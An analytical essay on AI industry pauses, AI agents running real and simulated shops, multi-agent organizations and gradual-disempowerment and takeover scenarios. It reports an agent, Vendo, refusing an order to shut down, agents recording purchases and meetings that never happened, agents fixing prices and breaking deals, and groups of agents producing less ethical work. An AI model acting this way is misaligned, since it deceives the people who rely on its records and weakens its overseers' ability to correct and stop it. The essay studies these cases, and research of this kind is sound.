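Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. The company removed this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. This is the competitive pressure that Dafoe described, in which anyone who gives up an effective method loses ground to rivals.

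Anthropic paused some work within months of dropping the promise, so it could still stop without one. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic can now decide each time whether stopping would hurt it too much. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented even the measures announced in November as experiments, not permanent commitments. Besides the delay, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its research on making models more capable.

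*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay, and a year's delay would put it nine months behind unless its rivals waited too.

OpenAI's experience suggests that an AI company can withstand a short delay. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Google had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures before its successor appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on an index of general ability, ahead of Google's best model at 60 but behind Anthropic's at 65. OpenAI also charged 20 per cent less for it than for the old model. OpenAI had lost some ground, though nobody can say how much the withdrawn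 model contributed to this. Investors were still discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic delayed its next model while it was in first place, when a delay does a company the least harm.

Most of the companies' statements do not call for a halt. Axios reported that by September the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing" and jointly signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

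In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If stopping is infeasible, the industry has escaped the control of the people running it, but if it is merely undesirable, they have chosen to continue, and nobody has found out whether they could stop. He mostly argues that stopping is undesirable, because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He seems to think that one company can stop but cannot make the others stop.

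Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is partly responsible for the pressure it complains about. Anthropic's strategy is to stay among the leaders and set an example that other companies will copy. Mowshowitz accepts that they sometimes copy it, but he argues that a strong competitor also makes them build more powerful systems faster, so the strategy does more harm than good if the example is not safe enough. Dario Amodei could answer that the other companies would race without Anthropic, and they probably would, although perhaps more slowly.

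### The government's choice

Amodei proposes a law that would bind all the leading developers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model that passes certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Such rules would keep Anthropic from losing ground by pausing alone, and they might also protect its lead. But anyone who wants to pause and fears losing to rivals has reason to ask for the same rules.

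The American government did not order OpenAI to delay Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had promised never to stifle AI. He then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

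This is poor evidence that AI development is beyond the state's control, because the state has not tried to stop it. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it. It could not end privately funded AI that way, but it could pass a law, which officials could enforce because the companies need chips, electricity and large buildings that can be found. Competition with China may explain why the government refuses to stop AI development, much as competition between companies explains why their pauses are short. But the refusal is still a decision by people who could have decided otherwise, as Melman would have pointed out.

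Any such law would require a better way to find out what the companies have stopped. Most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide what to disclose and when. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on the length of the pause. People who had read about the pause in September had no way of knowing for three weeks that it was over. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading company, with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators could have told the public that training had resumed.

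## Shops and offices run by AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by sending messages, searching the web and operating other software. They cannot threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Agents now run a few small shops, and researchers have put groups of them to work in simulated offices. Most of the shops have lost money, and people have often had to intervene.

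### A fridge in San Francisco

In early 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude, its AI model, run a shop in its San Francisco office. Customers took drinks and snacks from a small fridge and paid on an iPad. The agent, which staff called Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge, looked for suppliers online, and dealt with customers through the office's messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, supplied the goods and filled the fridge.

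Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told people to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius priced a large batch of them below cost. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

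On 31 March, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, made up a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic never found out what caused the behaviour.

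The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so its losses from discounts may not be typical of an ordinary shop. But it also passed up an $85 profit without being tricked.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering, but it still had to check with a person before buying anything. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The business was still tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales.

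Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash's management.

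Cash, the manager, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, ran on the same underlying model, so they had little knowledge to pool, unlike the specialists on Galbraith's committees. Cash also shared most of Claudius's weaknesses. A third agent that only designed and sold merchandise was more useful, because it had a separate job. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic compared this to bureaucracy, whose checklists preserve what earlier employees learned.

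Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over the same months, and its employees grew tired of asking for discounts. It ran no similar shop without a manager for comparison, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The agents remained easy to mislead about the law and who was in charge. They were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. Another employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Cash.

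Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tested the system in their newsroom. They forged a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers, and both agents accepted it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters got the entire stock for free and the machine went bankrupt.

The managers whom Berle and Means described knew who owned the company and could safely ignore the owners. Claudius would obey its principal but could not reliably tell who that was, so anyone who could imitate the board could run the shop.

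### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, hired painters by phone, interviewed applicants and took on two employees. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona.

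Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, exaggerates when he says that these businesses have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). People chose to open a shop, signed the lease and set the budget, and Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that people sort out employees' pay when Luna cancels a shift.

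By then the store had lost about $13,000, and Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent is almost $250 a day. Two full-time employees on San Francisco's minimum wage, roughly $19 an hour, would cost about another $220 a day. If the $500 refers to sales, that would leave almost nothing to pay for the goods.

In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, notes that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) alleges that Luna made false statements, surveilled staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, but an AI system wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence.

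Neither business has found many customers. According to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGate saw no customers when visiting the store in September. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running Mona were at least as much as customers spent.

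Many shops with human managers also fail, and there is no similar one to compare these shops with. The founders say they want to learn what AI can do, not to earn a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing for Andon Labs. Andon Labs covers the losses, so these businesses have not yet had to survive competition. The founders also argue that AI-run shops are coming regardless and say they would rather be first. This reasoning resembles what Ellul described, although no rival forced the founders to open a gift shop.

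Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it did better than the machine at *The Wall Street Journal*. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before.

Vendo also refused a request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. It may have been protecting itself, as Omohundro predicted, or acting as a loyal employee would if a customer told him to close the shop. Andon Labs would have had to give the order itself to find out which.

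### Cartels in a simulated market

Andon Labs can test many more models in a simulation. In the version described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, but this figure doesn't come from a person playing.

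In another version, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a summer test in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another. Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average.

The agents soon tried to fix prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized the same article, reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without instructions, and offered its rivals cheap stock if they followed its prices.

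The agents were told to make as much money as possible, so their pursuit of money is no evidence for instrumental convergence. Opus 5's attempt to control its rivals' supplies is better evidence, because nobody had asked it to do this and such control would help with many business goals.

Other Claude models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models, and the testers found no deception, but it earned less. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but it also did worse on a test of spatial reasoning, so it may have been a weaker model for this kind of work.

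These numbers can't be used to predict how often AI-run shops would break the law. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs itself warned that models behave differently in simulations. The talk showed a line from Fable 5's reasoning which said that the model could skip a payment because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway". An agent may cheat more than it would in a real shop if it treats the market as a game, or less if it treats it as a possible safety test.

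### Groups of agents compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several well-behaved agents would check one another's work, as a company might expect. They gave the same tasks to one agent and to groups of agents running on the same model. Group members had roles such as research director, cost analyst or intern.

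Ten tasks were to give consulting advice on problems that had got real companies into trouble with American regulators, such as how to increase a regional bank's profits or sell more painkillers. An AI grader scored each proposal both as business advice and against principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for Claude. The other two were to write software. One program recommended news from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

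With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. On the painkiller task, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 out of 7 for ethics and groups 3.42. Single agents refused more tasks outright, and the grader counted a refusal as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, more than three quarters of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the groups' work less ethical, although their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

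The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Agents with a wider view raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Agents reviewing software ran the existing tests and approved work that conflicted with their own. Winner had feared that human specialists would behave in much the same way, and Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt were similarly ignored.

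The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference between groups and single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

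In consulting and sepsis treatment, the ethical gap nearly disappeared, but so did the groups' advantage in business. Much of the groups' measured effectiveness seems to have come from a willingness to do harm. The trade-off in the software tasks was partly built in, because the researchers had designed them so that no program could do well on both ethics and effectiveness.

OpenAI's models did not show a consistent gap between working alone and working in a group. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores either way, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The experiment therefore shows that a group can behave worse than its members, but not that groups usually do. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the agents never had to deal with regulators, angry customers or lawyers.

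### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, considers how AI-run organizations would affect everyone outside them. It argues that institutions serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders.

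People can lose influence over companies and governments without any machine rebelling. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push each company and government to use it. They will then have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Deliberate forms of influence, such as strikes, will weaken too, because a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the strikers' work. Losses of influence in one area can also spread to others, because companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their money on changing laws and public opinion.

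The best evidence comes from countries with oil, whose rulers can pay for the state without taxing their citizens much. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

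Retired people are also a problem for the argument. Few of them work and none serve as soldiers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So votes can protect people the economy does not need. But this protection depends on officials, police and soldiers respecting election results, and for now these are still people with parents of their own. Oil states need such people too, so the evidence includes no government that could do without them.

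Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this could happen if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their systems to warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. He worried more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power. His answer is good for people who own powerful AI but offers less to those who have neither AI nor work to bargain with. Their position is close to that of the subjects of Mumford's king once the megamachine no longer needs human parts.

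### Companies that nobody steers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had described a related danger in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do almost their whole job. The companies that automate most grow fastest, so the others automate too. These companies increasingly trade with one another in what he calls a "production web", and their business becomes too fast and complicated for directors or regulators to follow.

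Share prices rise, so for a long time the owners see no reason to interfere. By the time people realize that the companies are not working for them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch argued that no single company or AI system causes this, because if one stopped, the others would take over its business. His argument combines Ellul's with Dafoe's mechanism of competition. It also resembles Scott Alexander's scenario of companies that trade steel and mining robots, except that Critch explains how the owners lose control.

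Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the story seemed to depend on AI systems that did not do what their owners wanted. An owner with an honest AI manager could ask whether the company was about to make the air unbreathable, and tell it to stop. Critch could answer that stopping one company would only help its rivals. But if every owner would die, they all have reason to support a common limit, and a government could impose one if it were still able to enforce it. The story therefore works only if governments fail as well as owners, and Critch has governments fall behind for the reason Stross gave, that the law is too slow.

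The shops in San Francisco and Stockholm can't serve as a test of this because they sell to people, a few humans can close them at any time, and they have not grown by automating.

### Staff who cannot resign

Mumford, Ellul, Galbraith and Winner all described machines made largely of people, and people can refuse an order, leak a document, strike or leave. This check on organizations worked at OpenAI, but it has often been weak. Robodebt, for example, ended only after people outside the departments went to court.

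AI agents can also refuse. Claudius turned down orders for dangerous goods, and single agents in the experiment by Shen and colleagues refused some harmful projects. Copies of one model might refuse together without having to organize. But while human employees get their scruples from families, professions and religions that their employer doesn't control, the company that trains a model largely decides what it will refuse. An employer who dislikes a model's refusals can retrain it or switch to another model.

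AI staff are much easier to investigate than human staff. Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction, and Shen and colleagues could read the emails in which agents shut out more cautious ones. They also tried 90 different arrangements of the consulting organization to see what changed, whereas a royal commission could not rerun Robodebt with a different official in charge. A developer who finds a fault can correct it in every copy at once, while a department would have to retrain its clerks one by one.

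These advantages belong to whoever holds the records and controls the training. Robodebt's officials also had records, and they withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman. Logs can replace a whistleblower only if someone independent has the right to read them. Investigators would also have to check the logs against other evidence, since Vendo noted purchases it had never made and Claudius recorded a meeting that had never happened.

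### A company with no members

A company usually has owners who can at least sell it or close it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that existing law may allow a company without any. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement, which contains the company's rules, says that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
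3. The person gives the company some money and then resigns as a member.

The company could still own property, make contracts and sue, and the software would in effect do these things through it. But a model law that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, because the model law does not list it among those that agreements may not change. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, thought courts would reject this reading because legislators had never meant to allow such a company. Two companies that owned each other might avoid the problem, since each would have a member.

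Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that such companies would suit criminals and terrorists. He doubted that states would prevent the companies, because states compete for the fees companies pay to register.

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. These laws stop the state from treating software as a legal person, but Bayern's method does not depend on such treatment, because the legal person is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or officers. Wyoming, by contrast, has let software manage certain LLCs since 2021, as long as somebody can update the software.

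In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that countries could make AI systems legal persons but should not. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company is a group of people, and investigators can ultimately trace its decisions to some of them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. The European Parliament suggested such a status for robots in 2017, but by 2020 it had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

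Chesterman would instead keep people responsible, with strict duties of oversight and money set aside to pay for harm. Bayern's company would be a problem for this approach because it would legally be a group of people but have nobody in it. It would still need a bank account, and American banks must normally identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. The company could pay someone to sign as that person, but investigators would then have the signer's name.
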